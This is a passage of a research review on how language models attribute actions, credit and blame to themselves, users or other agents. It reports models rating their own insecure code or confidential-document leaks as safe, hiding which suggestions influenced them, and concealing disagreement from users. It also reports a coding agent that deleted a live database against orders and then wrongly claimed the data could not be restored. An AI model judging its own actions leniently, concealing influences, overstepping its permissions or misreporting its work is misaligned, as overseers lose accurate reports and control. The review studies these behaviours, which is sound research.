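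The visible answer about a city's latitude made a difference only when it counted as the model's own. The evidence would justify the reverse, because another model's answer is some evidence about the latitude if that model does better than guessing, while the model's own earlier answer adds nothing to what it already knew.

Despite the name of the bias, the experiment varied authorship but not choice, since Gemma always picked its first answer itself. If Gemma held just as firmly to an answer that a user had instructed it to write, authorship would be enough to produce the bias, whereas if it gave that answer up more easily, choice would matter as well.

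### More lenient towards its own actions

A model can judge its own actions as well as its beliefs. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate how correct or risky an action was, such as changing a program or sending an email. The same action appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation in one version, and in the assistant's own earlier turn in another.

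Models rated the same action as more correct or less risky when it was in their own turn of the conversation, though not every model did so in every task. In one of the programming tasks, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the code was in its own turn. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had leaked them itself earlier. The leniency was greater for bad work than for good. When GPT-5 judged its own code, its ratings rose more for code that failed its tests than for code that passed.

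Telling a model who had written the code had little effect on how leniently the model rated it. Khullar and colleagues left the code in the user's turn and told the model that it had written the code, told it that another model had, or said nothing about who wrote it. Average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten.

The leniency was much weaker, and often vanished, when Khullar and colleagues put one model's code into another model's turn, so actual authorship mattered too. They use this to answer the objection that models judge more kindly merely because the rating is requested in a follow-up question. If that were the cause, code written by other models would have benefited too. The result suggests that the models recognised their own work, though the experiment does not show how.

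The pattern is less consistent outside programming. Models were sometimes lenient about risky computer actions that they had not generated. When they judged the harmfulness of essays they had not written, placing the essay in the assistant's turn had mixed effects. Claude 3.5 Haiku became more lenient by 0.74 points out of ten, while Gemma 3 27B became harsher by 2.42.

In the programming task, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the program that told the model to do something unsafe, and kept only the cases in which it obeyed. The models were therefore lenient about insecure code even when someone else had told them to write it. Without a matching set of insecure programs that the models chose to write unprompted, we cannot tell whether following an instruction reduced the bias.

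A multiple-choice version comes closer to isolating the effect of choosing. The model rated every option, picked one, and then rated them all again. Khullar and colleagues compared the change in rating for the option it picked with the change for options they inserted in the assistant's turn as if the model had picked them. If only position in the conversation mattered, both would gain equally. The picked option gained more, although the effect was weaker and less consistent than in the programming tasks. However, the picked option is also the one that fits the model's existing views, so a preference for consistency could raise its rating even if choosing has no effect.

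### What the word "your" can do

Kumaran and colleagues removed a bias by changing the stated author, while Khullar and colleagues found that stating the author had very little effect. The results may differ because of the material. A model can tell who produced a single letter or number only from the label, but a long piece of code contains many other clues to its author, so the label may matter less.

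Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, provide more evidence on the label. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas with answers from 1 to 7 and recorded how probable each answer was. Then they asked again, after planting a position that the model had not favoured. They counted the model as committed if it now gave the planted position a higher probability than its original favourite. In one experiment, they described the planted position as the previous answer of the model itself, of the user or of another AI:

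| Model | Credited to the model | Credited to the user | Credited to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The model had not written or chosen any of these positions, so the effect came entirely from the claim that it had written them. Much of the effect came from the word "your". GPT-4o committed to the planted position 80.6 per cent of the time when prompted to note "your" previous answer, compared with 13.3 per cent when "your" was left out.

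The other five models, most of them newer, were much harder to sway. The gap between positions credited to the model and those credited to another AI was 5 to 27 percentage points, and for GPT-5.4 the word "your" made almost no difference. Lehr and colleagues' results come from GPT-4o, one of the models most easily swayed by a claim about its own past. Repeating their work with newer models might show a much smaller shift.

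In a separate experiment, Wang and Koch introduced the planted position as a memory ("your previous answer was X"), as an instruction to consider it, or as a view that some people find reasonable. GPT-4o committed to 90 per cent of the supposed memories and 29 per cent of the suggestions. An instruction to consider a view is much weaker than an order to adopt it, so the comparison provides little evidence about obedience.

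They then argued against every position that a model had adopted. GPT-4o kept about a quarter of them, with no significant difference between those it had adopted as a memory, an instruction or a suggestion. It therefore appeared to hold a position that came from an instruction as firmly as one that seemed to be its own, but the way dilemmas were selected into the groups could have hidden a difference. Almost any dilemma could enter the memory group, whereas only those on which GPT-4o was easily swayed could enter the suggestion group.

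### Crossing the two

No experiment among these varies authorship and choice independently of each other:

| Study | Who was the author? | Who chose the content? |
|---|---|---|
| Lehr and colleagues | Always the model | Varied: a nominal choice or a demand |
| Cummins and colleagues | Varied | Not varied |
| Sleegers and colleagues (people) | Always the participant | Varied: high or low choice |
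| Kumaran and colleagues | Varied by what the model was told | Not varied |
| Khullar and colleagues | Varied by turn, by statement and by actual origin | Varied only in the multiple-choice task |
| Wang and Koch | Varied by what the model was told | Varied weakly, in a separate experiment |

The essay procedure could combine them. A model would first write an essay about a politician, and researchers would then replay that essay in four conversations. In two, the essay would appear in the assistant's turn, after either an offer of a choice or a demand. In the other two, the user would present it as the work of another AI, which had either chosen its side or received an order. Because the essay would be the same in all four, its quality could not explain any difference in the ratings.

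If mentioning a choice raised the ratings equally for both authors, the wording of the prompt would explain the increase, rather than ownership. If choice mattered only for the model's own essay, that would be the first good sign that a model treats what it chose as more its own than what it wrote to order.

Even then, the model might be reasoning about the assistant as it would about any writer. Researchers could also ask it to predict how the other AI would rate the politician. If it predicted the same gap between writers who had a choice and writers who were under orders, whether the writer was itself or the other AI, its general knowledge of writers would be enough to explain the effect. That knowledge would not be enough if the gap were clearly larger for itself.

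## How language-model agents assign outcomes to themselves, the user or others

Influence attribution is a language model's report of whether a particular input, such as a user's suggestion, changed its answer. Outcome attribution is its assignment of credit, blame or causation for a result. A person who says "I was only told to" makes both kinds of attribution, claiming that they would have acted differently without the order and that whoever gave it should take some of the blame. Researchers have tested language models on both, but mostly in separate experiments and seldom with orders.

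### Whether a suggestion changed the answer

Influence is easier to check than blame, because researchers can remove the suggestion and run the model again. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave models questions along with a hesitant suggestion from the user: "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." Each model had to end its reply with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none". They then asked the same question four times without the suggestion and sorted the cases:

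- The suggestion was influential if the model had given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four runs without the suggestion.
- It was non-influential if the model had given a different answer, or if it gave the suggested answer at least three times without being prompted.
- If two of the four runs matched the suggestion, they left the case out.

Suppose a user suggests that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model agrees. If the model answers "Canberra" in all four runs without the suggestion, the user changed its answer, so it should credit the user. If the user suggests Canberra and the model would have given that answer anyway, it should write "none".

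The test is less reliable when a model is unsure. If the model would give the suggested answer half the time on its own, then after four runs the test will label the suggestion influential with probability 5/16, label it non-influential with the same probability, and otherwise leave the case out. Some apparent mistakes may therefore come from the labels.

Zhou and colleagues score the models by balanced accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake equally:

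balanced accuracy = ½ · [P(credits | influential) + P(does not credit | non-influential)]

A model scores 0.50 if it always credits the user or never does. The table shows results for some of the eleven frontier models (the most capable commercial ones) on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions.

| Model | Credited an influential suggestion | Credited a non-influential suggestion | Balanced accuracy |
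|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

Nine of the eleven models credited the user in only 1 to 31 per cent of the cases where the user's suggestion had influenced their answer. GPT-5 mini credited the user often, but did so almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference. Suggestions seldom changed the models' answers. Even on questions about misconceptions, where the models were easiest to sway, wrong suggestions did so at most 11.8 per cent of the time.

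The models could sometimes report what had influenced them, but whether they did so seems to depend heavily on where the information appeared and how it was presented. When the researchers put an answer key in the system prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro credited it in 92 per cent of the 40 cases where it influenced the answer, but it credited only 8 per cent of influential suggestions from users. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, crediting 16 per cent of influential user suggestions but none of the eight influential answer keys.

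### What training changes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may see only the answer. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-8B, on reasoning to which they had added a sentence acknowledging the user's influence whenever a suggestion was influential. The model learned to acknowledge this influence fairly well in its reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.74. But in its final line it credited none of the influential suggestions, for a balanced accuracy of 0.50. The gap remained when the researchers excluded that line from training, so the model had not simply learned to write "none" from the examples.

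They then trained the model directly to write the final line, using a method called CREDIT, which kept the model's reasoning and answer and replaced only the last line with the result of the removal test. When the user's suggestion had influenced the answer, the new line identified the suggestion and stated that the model would not have given this answer without it. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. A control model trained on the same lines, shuffled among the examples, stayed at 0.50, so learning the format was not enough to improve accuracy.

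Part of this improvement requires little self-knowledge. A rule that credits the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion scored between 0.76 and 0.89, because a model rarely gives a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced it. The rule fails when the model agrees with the user, because it credits the user even if the model would have given that answer anyway. In those cases, training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.77, so the model had learned more than the rule.

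The trained model may have learned to recognise questions that it would have got wrong by itself. Zhou and colleagues found that CREDIT did better than asking the untrained model whether it knew the answer, but they do not claim that CREDIT gives the model access to its own processing. They compare the task to the way people infer the causes of their own behaviour, an idea similar to Wegner and Wheatley's theory of will.

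The skill also transferred unevenly. A version trained only on user suggestions got worse at crediting search results, with balanced accuracy falling from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either the user or nothing. Training on four kinds of information helped with some unfamiliar kinds but hardly at all with notes in the system prompt. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the trained model had failed to credit an influence, and in 32 of them the model presented the borrowed answer as its own knowledge.

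### Taking over the user's idea

An agent working on a longer task can describe a user's suggestion as its own idea. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a plausible but misleading suggestion, such as a wrong diagnosis of a software bug, to tasks from six existing benchmarks. The tasks and their correct solutions stayed the same, so an agent could still succeed by ignoring the advice. All five models tested did worse overall. The largest drop was in Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on a set of command-line tasks, which fell from 67.4 to 36.0 per cent.

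Wu and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes presented a user's misleading suggestion as their own hypothesis. In one case, a user wrongly blamed a particular function for a bug, and the agent then called the same diagnosis its "gut feeling". To measure this, the researchers had a language model extract every statement in which an agent said whose idea something was, then check which of these concerned the misleading suggestion. They also ran the same tasks without the suggestion to see how often the judging model would link a statement to it by mistake, for instance because both used the same technical terms. In both models analysed, the rate at which agents presented the idea as their own more than doubled when the suggestion was included.

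People who follow orders tend to do the opposite and describe their actions as less their own. But the increase also has simpler explanations. Agents probably discuss an idea more when someone has proposed it, so statements that credit the user could increase as well. The share of borrowed ideas that agents claim as their own would be a better measure. The wording of the advice may also have contributed, because Wu and colleagues required every suggestion for these tasks to begin with "I think". An agent that repeated the advice closely would then sound as if it were giving its own opinion.

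A second analysis points in the same direction without relying on pronouns. Wu and colleagues sorted the passages in which agents went along with bad advice. Depending on the model, agents accepted the advice as fact without evaluating it in 54 to 89 per cent of these passages and appealed to the user's authority in only 2 to 10 per cent, perhaps because they had received a suggestion rather than an order. Wu and colleagues also describe transcripts in which an agent realised that the advice had failed, blamed itself and complied anyway.

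Agents sometimes disagreed with a request in their reasoning but did not tell the user. In simulated customer-service conversations, three Gemini models recognised the problem with a request in 92.1 per cent of transcripts on average. In 23 to 34 per cent of those transcripts, depending on the model, they did not express their disagreement to the user. As in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a user who sees only the reply would be misled about how the agent reached its decision.

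In one test, Wu and colleagues ordered two models to follow the user's advice exactly when fixing software bugs. The models still solved 50.2 and 60.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 68.8 and 70.8 per cent when the advice was optional. Their analysis of whose idea it was compared only runs with and without a suggestion. Applying it to the runs with an order could show whether models credit the user more readily when the models have to follow the advice.

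### Sharing credit and blame

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studies how models judge others, draws on theories from social psychology to separate responsibility from blame. According to Bernard Weiner's theory, people first ask whether a person or the situation caused an outcome. If a person caused it, they ask whether that person could control it, then consider mitigating circumstances, which can reduce blame even when the person remains responsible. An agent could therefore accept less blame for an act it was ordered to perform while still representing the act as entirely its own.

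Researchers can study these judgments in the first person when an agent shares an outcome with another player. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had 800 agents play a foraging game that 764 people had played earlier. Every agent was a copy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, instructed to be cautious, neutral or bold. Players chose one of nine locations. Locations further along offered a bigger reward but a greater risk of a predator attack. In pairs, the players chose separately, went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result equally.

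After each round, each player divided responsibility between itself and its partner on a five-level scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 1 (all its own). The instructions called this credit after a success and blame after an attack. On average, people claimed 0.081 more credit than blame, an egocentric bias, while agents claimed 0.031 more. The table shows the averages by whether the player had chosen a safer or riskier location than its partner.

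| Player's choice | People: credit | People: blame | Agents: credit | Agents: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer than partner's | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Same as partner's | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Riskier than partner's | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

A cautious choice reduces both the potential reward and the risk of an attack, so a cautious player would be consistent in taking less than half of both the credit and the blame. Cautious agents did this, but cautious people took nearly half of the credit and much less of the blame. Among agents, the bias came mainly from the riskier player, which took more credit for a success than blame for an attack.

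The smaller average bias may reflect a habit of splitting responsibility equally, and the agents may have been more clearly biased when they departed from it. They chose the midpoint of the scale on 74 per cent of rounds and never used the top level. If midpoints were equally common after successes and attacks, the whole bias came from the other 26 per cent, where the difference between credit and blame would average about 0.12.

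Okada and colleagues also checked whether these judgments were related to players' behavior. People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences showed less egocentric bias, even after the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. Among agents, the relationship disappeared with that control, so their ratings were a poor guide to how they treated their partners. The experiment covered only one model, and its agents always chose their own locations, so it did not test how following an order would change the ratings.

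### The same failure from two roles

Actor-observer asymmetry is the tendency to explain one's own failures by circumstances and other people's by their character or ability. For example, a driver who arrives late blames the traffic, while the colleague who was waiting blames the driver. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this tendency in language models using 200 invented transcripts of failures with no clear cause. In half of them an agent worked for a person, and in the other half a planning agent gave directions to an agent that carried them out.

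Each model judged every transcript twice and had to choose between an internal cause, meaning a fault of the agent, and an external one. The transcript stayed the same, but the system prompt made the model either the agent reflecting on its own failure or an outside auditor. Adding up the reported combinations of answers gives the percentage of cases in which each model blamed the agent:

| Model | Working for a person: as the agent | Working for a person: as the auditor | Working with an agent: as the agent | Working with an agent: as the auditor |
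|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95% | 99% | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 94% | 43% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 96% | 39% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 80% | 35% | 61% |

All of these models blamed the agent less often when they played the agent. When the agent had worked for a person, the difference for GPT-5.1 was small and could easily be chance. It excused the agent only when playing the agent in five cases, and only when playing the auditor in one. For GPT-5, the corresponding counts were 22 and one.

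For every model in the table except Qwen3-4B, it mattered more whether the agent had worked with a person or another agent than which role the model played. When GPT-5.1 played the agent, it attributed the failure to an external cause in 5 per cent of the cases with a person and 55 per cent of those with another agent, where that cause could be the planner's directions. Of the results in these studies, this is the closest to an agent excusing itself because it was following instructions. But the two sets contained different failures, which might account for much of the gap. Post-training might also teach a model to avoid blaming users without teaching it to avoid blaming other agents.

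None of these models had caused the failures. GPT-5.1 had written the transcripts, and the models took or avoided responsibility because a prompt assigned them a role. In Khullar and colleagues' work, by contrast, models were more lenient about actions they had generated themselves. Li and colleagues' result shows that playing the role of the actor is enough to shift blame, without any memory or recognition of having acted.

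The study also included tasks in which the cause of a failure was known. One stage retrieved evidence, and an agent then answered a question from it. A failure was external to the answering agent if the evidence was incomplete, and internal if the evidence was complete but the answer was wrong. QwQ-32B, prompted to be either a defensive agent or a critical observer, identified the cause correctly in 54.9 per cent of cases about financial documents. Switching roles changed its verdict in 18.1 per cent of these cases. Since one prompt asked it to be defensive, it may have changed some verdicts because it was following that instruction.

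Li and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to state its role's first reaction, argue against it and settle on a cause that fitted the evidence. The model was correct 71.2 per cent of the time and changed its verdict in 12.4 per cent of cases. As with CREDIT, training on known causes improved the model's explanations, but this does not show that it had any special access to what it had done.

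### An excuse that came from position

Agents can appear to excuse themselves only because of their position in a process. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a six-step supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods in a shop. An agent handled each step and filed a report. In the faulty runs, one of the first five steps introduced a defect, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. Agents that noticed a problem could name the step where they thought it had begun.

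In versions where a different company owned each step, agents based on GPT-4.1 mini correctly located 37.2 per cent of defects from another company, but only 6.1 per cent of those from their own. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 63.8 and 18.5 per cent. At first sight, the agents appeared to be protecting their employers.

Arslan shows that this comparison is misleading. When each company owns one step, only the agent at the step where a defect enters can judge a defect from its own company. That agent sees the defect in the material it receives, so it reasonably concludes that the problem began earlier. Agents later in the chain judge other companies' defects from more steps away.

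When Arslan controlled for the distance between the agent and the defect, the apparent bias disappeared. In runs where one company owned the whole chain, so there was no other company to blame, accuracy one step after the defect still varied from 5.4 to 97.7 per cent, depending on where the defect had entered. Results at matching positions were almost the same when three companies shared the chain, so company ownership did not explain the errors.

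When a record was missing, GPT-4.1 mini named the first step as the source in 95 per cent of episodes, whichever step was at fault. An agent at any later step could therefore seem to be shifting blame to someone else.

In another part of the study, Arslan varied responsibility more directly, instructing some agents that each was individually responsible for flagging problems and others that they shared the responsibility. Before collecting the data, Arslan predicted that sharing responsibility would reduce reporting more as the number of companies grew, but neither model's results supported this. Because the experiment measured whether agents raised an alarm, it did not test whether shared responsibility made them feel or describe their actions as less their own.

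### An agent's account of its own mistake

In July 2025, Fortune and other news outlets reported that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was testing the agent and had told it not to make further changes. When he asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked and made a catastrophic error of judgment. It also told him that he could not restore the data by returning to an earlier version, but he managed to recover it.

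The agent accepted full blame for the deletion, which nobody had ordered, but this may not show that it registered the act as its own. It wrote its explanation afterwards, in reply to an upset user, and the conversation already showed what it had done. A different model reading the same conversation might have written a very similar apology. After a serious mistake, people often say that they panicked, so a model is likely to write the same even if nothing like panic occurred inside it.

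In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 accepted fault for 95 of the 100 failures in which it played an agent working for a person, although it had taken no part in any of them. Accepting blame is therefore weak evidence that a model represents itself as the cause. Logs can confirm that an agent deleted a database, but its confession cannot show what its activations represented at the time. A fluent account can also be wrong about checkable facts, as the agent's mistaken claim about recovering the data shows.

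Okada and colleagues warn against relying on agents' reports to oversee them. Arslan's study shows how such reports can mislead a separate auditor. In 59.5 per cent of the faulty episodes with GPT-4.1 mini that Arslan analysed, none of the agents named the true source of the defect. The auditor, another model that read only the agents' reports, identified it in 4.1 per cent of these episodes. When Arslan removed the clause stating each agent's suspected source and left the rest of the reports unchanged, the auditor's accuracy rose to 45.2 per cent. When the agents were right, removing the clause lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5 to 55.7 per cent.

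### Ordered harm and chosen harm

In a direct counterpart of Caspar and colleagues' experiment, a model would cause the same harm either on someone's orders or by its own choice, and researchers would then ask who was responsible. No published experiment seems to have done this. Zhou and colleagues and Wu and colleagues mostly used suggestions rather than orders, Okada and colleagues' agents always chose for themselves, and Li and colleagues' models judged failures they had not caused.

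*VirtualCrime* (2026), which tests models in simulated crimes, comes closest to testing how agents assign outcomes to themselves, the user or others. It lists three actions and asks the model whether it produced them, and whether they came from explicit user instructions or its own decision. The model can also deny that the actions happened or decline to answer. Different versions of the question include different statements about responsibility. In one version, the model is told that responsibility belongs to the user if the user explicitly directed the details of the plan, whereas details the model formed by itself reflect its own judgment more directly.

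An experiment can separate what a model did from the consequences of admitting it by keeping the actions the same and varying whether the model reads that the user is responsible for instructed plans. If reading this made the model more likely to attribute the actions to the user, its answer would be at least partly an excuse. To study the effect of orders, the experiment would also need to vary who actually specified the plan and compare the model's answers with the transcript. It would have to ask about causation and blame separately, because the answer "I did it, but the user is to blame" still attributes the act to the model.

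## What would count as a functional analogue of reduced ownership

An agent can blame the user for an action and still represent the action as its own, so blame alone cannot show reduced ownership. In people, an order also changes how they perceive the timing of an outcome that they caused themselves. A functional analogue in a machine would have to meet four conditions:

- The agent performs the action, and the action causes the outcome.
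- A state inside the agent depends on whether someone else specified the action, even when the action and its effects are the same.
- That state lowers how far the agent treats the action or outcome as its own.
- The lowering affects something later, such as a judgment, what the agent learns or how it tries to control events.

To measure the lowering without asking the agent, researchers need a sign of ownership in its behaviour. They could use any difference between how the agent responds to its own action and how it responds to the same action by someone else. It might defend its own decisions more stubbornly, for example, or work harder to repair damage it caused. An order reduces ownership if it moves the agent's response towards the one it gives to other agents' actions. If *Y* is the strength of the response, the size of the reduction is

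*r* = (*Y*(chosen) − *Y*(ordered)) / (*Y*(chosen) − *Y*(other))

The reduction in ownership, *r*, runs from 0, where the agent treats an ordered action as fully its own, to 1, where it treats the action as someone else's. In Caspar and colleagues' second experiment, responsibility ratings were 87 per cent for free choices, 35 per cent under orders and 18 per cent when the experimenter pushed the participant's finger. If the pushed finger counts as someone else's action, *r* is (87 − 35) / (87 − 18), or about 0.75.

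The same calculation works for a model. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, Gemma changed its own visible answer in 13.1 per cent of cases and an answer credited to another model in 33.2 per cent. If it changed 23 per cent of the answers a user had ordered it to give, *r* would be about 0.5. If an agent responds to its own and others' actions in the same way, the denominator is zero, and on that measure the agent has no ownership that an order could reduce.

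### Surprise and stored intentions

Prediction error is the oldest candidate for a functional analogue of reduced ownership. G. and Lindsey's version of it is Llama's record of how surprising the latest token was. This record affects how certain the model is about the next token and partly explains why it processes its own text differently from other text.

But this measure would increase ownership when the model follows an order, when it should reduce it. Suppose a model that can name any food outputs "pizza" half the time. The word's surprise is then 0.69 nats. If the user asks for pizza and the probability rises to 0.99, the surprise falls to 0.01 nats, which should make the answer seem more the model's own. Measuring surprise relative to its expected value under the model's distribution only removes the difference, because the surprise of a model's own words matches that value on average,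 whoever picked the topic.

Instructions to play a character are a partial exception. G. and Lindsey told five models to write as pirates, and each was still more certain about its own pirate text than about the others'. They then had Llama write as one of eight characters and read as another. Its entropy was lower when the two characters matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. The effect is therefore slightly weaker for text in an assigned character, which looks a little like reduced ownership. Familiarity is a simpler explanation, because post-training gives a model far more practice as the assistant than as a pirate.

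The match between an answer and a stored intention comes closer to ownership, because it controls whether Llama disowns the start of an answer. But when the model follows an order, the order supplies the intention, so the answer should match it very well. Following an order could weaken the match only if the model also kept a record of what it would otherwise have said. Ownership would then fall only when the order conflicted with that record.

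Nobody has shown that the comparison affects anything except Llama's judgment of whether someone else wrote the start of its answer. The simpler explanation is still that the model only checks whether an answer fits the request.

### A record of who set the goal

A record of who set the goal depends by definition on the order. A model must process an instruction to follow it, so some trace of the order certainly exists, and a probe could easily distinguish "choose a server" from "shut down server A". Whether any such trace lowers ownership is an open question. If nothing else in the network uses the trace, it is only a label, like the agency estimate in Kahl and Kopp's handwriting model.

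The closest evidence concerns who wrote a text. Li, Li and colleagues could make models disown text in the assistant's turn by editing a small part of their activations. In G. and Lindsey's simulated conversations, five post-trained models had much lower entropy in the assistant's turns than in the user's. Models clearly respond to whose turn it is. But an essay written to order and an essay on a freely chosen subject both carry the assistant's label, so a model that tracked who set the goal would have to represent that separately from whose turn it is.

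Two simpler explanations compete with this candidate. A probe may detect the wording of the order, as probably happened with Luikham's instructed lies. A model may behave differently after an order because its context includes what the user wants. If a user tells an agent to delete a folder, the agent has good reason not to restore it, even if it attributes the deletion entirely to itself.

### Instructed behaviour that carries over less

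Inoculation prompting means asking a language model for an unwanted behaviour during training, which reduces how much of it the model shows later. Similarly, someone whose manager orders her to be curt with callers for a day need not conclude that she is a curt person. Of the five candidates, inoculation prompting has the best evidence of a lasting effect on a model's behaviour.

It is weaker on the other conditions. Most of the experiments used responses that the model had not produced, so the model had no action to own or disown. A simpler explanation is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn, which does not require a record of who asked.

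Even if orders had a special effect, this could be sensible learning. An action taken under an order is poor evidence of what an agent should do without one. A hotel guest told to leave by the fire exit during a drill has no reason to use it the next morning, and he would learn as little from watching another guest follow the same instruction. To show reduced ownership, an order would have to weaken a model's learning from its own actions more than its learning from someone else's.

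### Holding the user responsible

A statement such as "I deleted it because you asked me to" is the easiest candidate to observe. It is a judgment about an outcome, made after the act, and it depends on the user's order. But the statement is text the model writes, and the causal role must be filled by a state that produces such judgments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, separates behaviour, internal representations and mechanisms, and treats a model's reports about itself as weak evidence. A sentence that blames the user is behaviour, and many different mechanisms could produce it.

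If a model claims less responsibility for an act it was ordered to perform, the most obvious explanation is that it read the order in the conversation and applied ordinary moral norms, which assign part of the blame to whoever gave the order. Any competent model could apply those norms to a transcript of strangers. Training in politeness can have the opposite effect and make a model accept more blame, which may be why GPT-5.1, playing an agent that worked for a person, almost always accepted fault for failures it had not caused.

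### What an assistant is like without orders

The experiments on people included a free condition as a baseline for undiminished agency. An assistant has no obvious equivalent, because almost everything it does is a response to a request. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. If orders reduce ownership, an assistant might always be in the reduced state. Or post-training might have made following requests so much a part of how the assistant acts that orders don't reduce its ownership.

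In the human baseline, however, Caspar and colleagues set the whole task, and the participant was free only to pick one of two keys. An assistant has the same freedom when a user asks it to choose a restaurant. In Chai and Railton's example of a driverless car, the passenger names the destination and the car works out the rest, but a passenger could also dictate every turn. The two journeys can be compared without a car that chooses its own destination.

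The comparison with other agents' actions also helps to interpret a finding of no difference between chosen and ordered actions. Suppose an agent repairs the damage 80 per cent of the time whether it chose the harmful action or followed an order. If it repairs the same damage only 40 per cent of the time when another agent caused it, it treats both kinds of action as its own, and orders have not reduced its ownership. If it repairs that damage 80 per cent of the time too, this measure reveals no ownership in either case. An assistant whose ownership was always reduced would be hard to tell from one that never had much. Without a fuller state for comparison, calling its ownership "reduced" would add no information.

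Open-ended tasks are the natural place to look for a fuller state. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a memory they could write to and an operator they could message, and ran each model three times. The system prompt said, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent ended each cycle with a private note that became its input for the next.

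GPT-5 and o3 agents took on projects in all six of their runs. One o3 agent designed a search algorithm based on ants that leave repellent trails, wrote a program to test it and found four bugs by reading through the code. Claude Opus 4.1 agents enquired into their own nature in all three of their runs, while Grok 4 did something different each time. One Gemini agent tried to predict its own next action and got it wrong.

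These agents were probably not uninstructed. The same system prompt described the agent as a system designed for continuous exploration and required it to choose what to explore, so an agent that explored was following instructions. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that it was free exploration. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and built-in biases rather than to self-awareness. The settings also allowed little randomness, which makes repeated runs more alike.

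Open-ended prompts are also unusual. If 99% of a model's training conversations contain a specific request, a conversation without one carries 6.6 bits of surprise, compared with 0.01 bits for one with a request. A difference between the two kinds of conversation might therefore reflect unfamiliarity rather than greater ownership.

Szeider's set-up could still provide a fairer comparison. An agent's private note often contains a plan for the next cycle. Researchers could give that plan to a copy of the agent as a message from the operator. Both copies would then carry out the same plan in the same unusual surroundings, and only the plan's apparent source would differ.

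### Whether a model could own anything

The four conditions draw on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role rather than by what it is made of. They rest on a weaker claim than functionalism, because a functional analogue need not be a mental state. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes the functional side of agency, which indicators can track, from the phenomenal side, which is what it is like to act.

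A common complaint about functional definitions is that they include too many systems. For example, a hotel's booking program cancels a room, records that the guest requested the cancellation and charges the guest a fee. The program acted, its record depends on the request, and the record later determines who pays. A functionalist can answer that the program treats none of its actions as its own, so there is no ownership for the record to reduce. The program would also rank very low as an agent on Chai and Railton's account, because they describe agency as a set of capacities that work together, including forming expectations, planning and learning when results differ from expectations.

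This answer requires first showing that a language model is an agent. Wong argues in *Interrogating artificial agency* that asking whether behaviour is a system's own action assumes that the system can act at all. He thinks that neither behaviour nor internal structure alone can settle whether it can. Behaviour misleads because people readily see agency even in moving triangles, and tests of internal structure tend to exclude anything that isn't built like a human being.

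In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models own anything they produce. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments, and that such an agent must have states that mean something to it and be able to take its actions as its own. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there is no dog, but a thermometer that gives the wrong reading is merely faulty, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. They calculate probabilities and sample from them, and in his view the randomness makes their output unpredictable without making them its authors. If he is right, orders cannot reduce a model's ownership, because the model has none.

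He answers four objections:

- Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" treats a system as having beliefs if this helps to predict what it does. Keshet replies that a useful prediction doesn't make the beliefs meaningful to the system.
- Functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough. He replies that matching inputs to outputs as a person would does not make the outputs commitments.
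- Compatibilists hold that a free action can have causes, provided the agent responds to reasons. He accepts this but says that models follow statistical correlations and do not recognise reasons as reasons.
- Models can produce sophisticated moral arguments. He replies that a model may insist on keeping promises in one conversation and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two.

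His reply to functionalism is the weakest. The objection, as he states it, concerns the causal roles of states inside the system, but he answers a claim about inputs and outputs. His reply would not apply to a state that met all four conditions, because that state would be internal. He also writes that a model's computation involves no self-reference or ownership, which experiments can test. Li, Li and colleagues' edits changed whether a model attributed text to itself, which is evidence against the part about self-reference.

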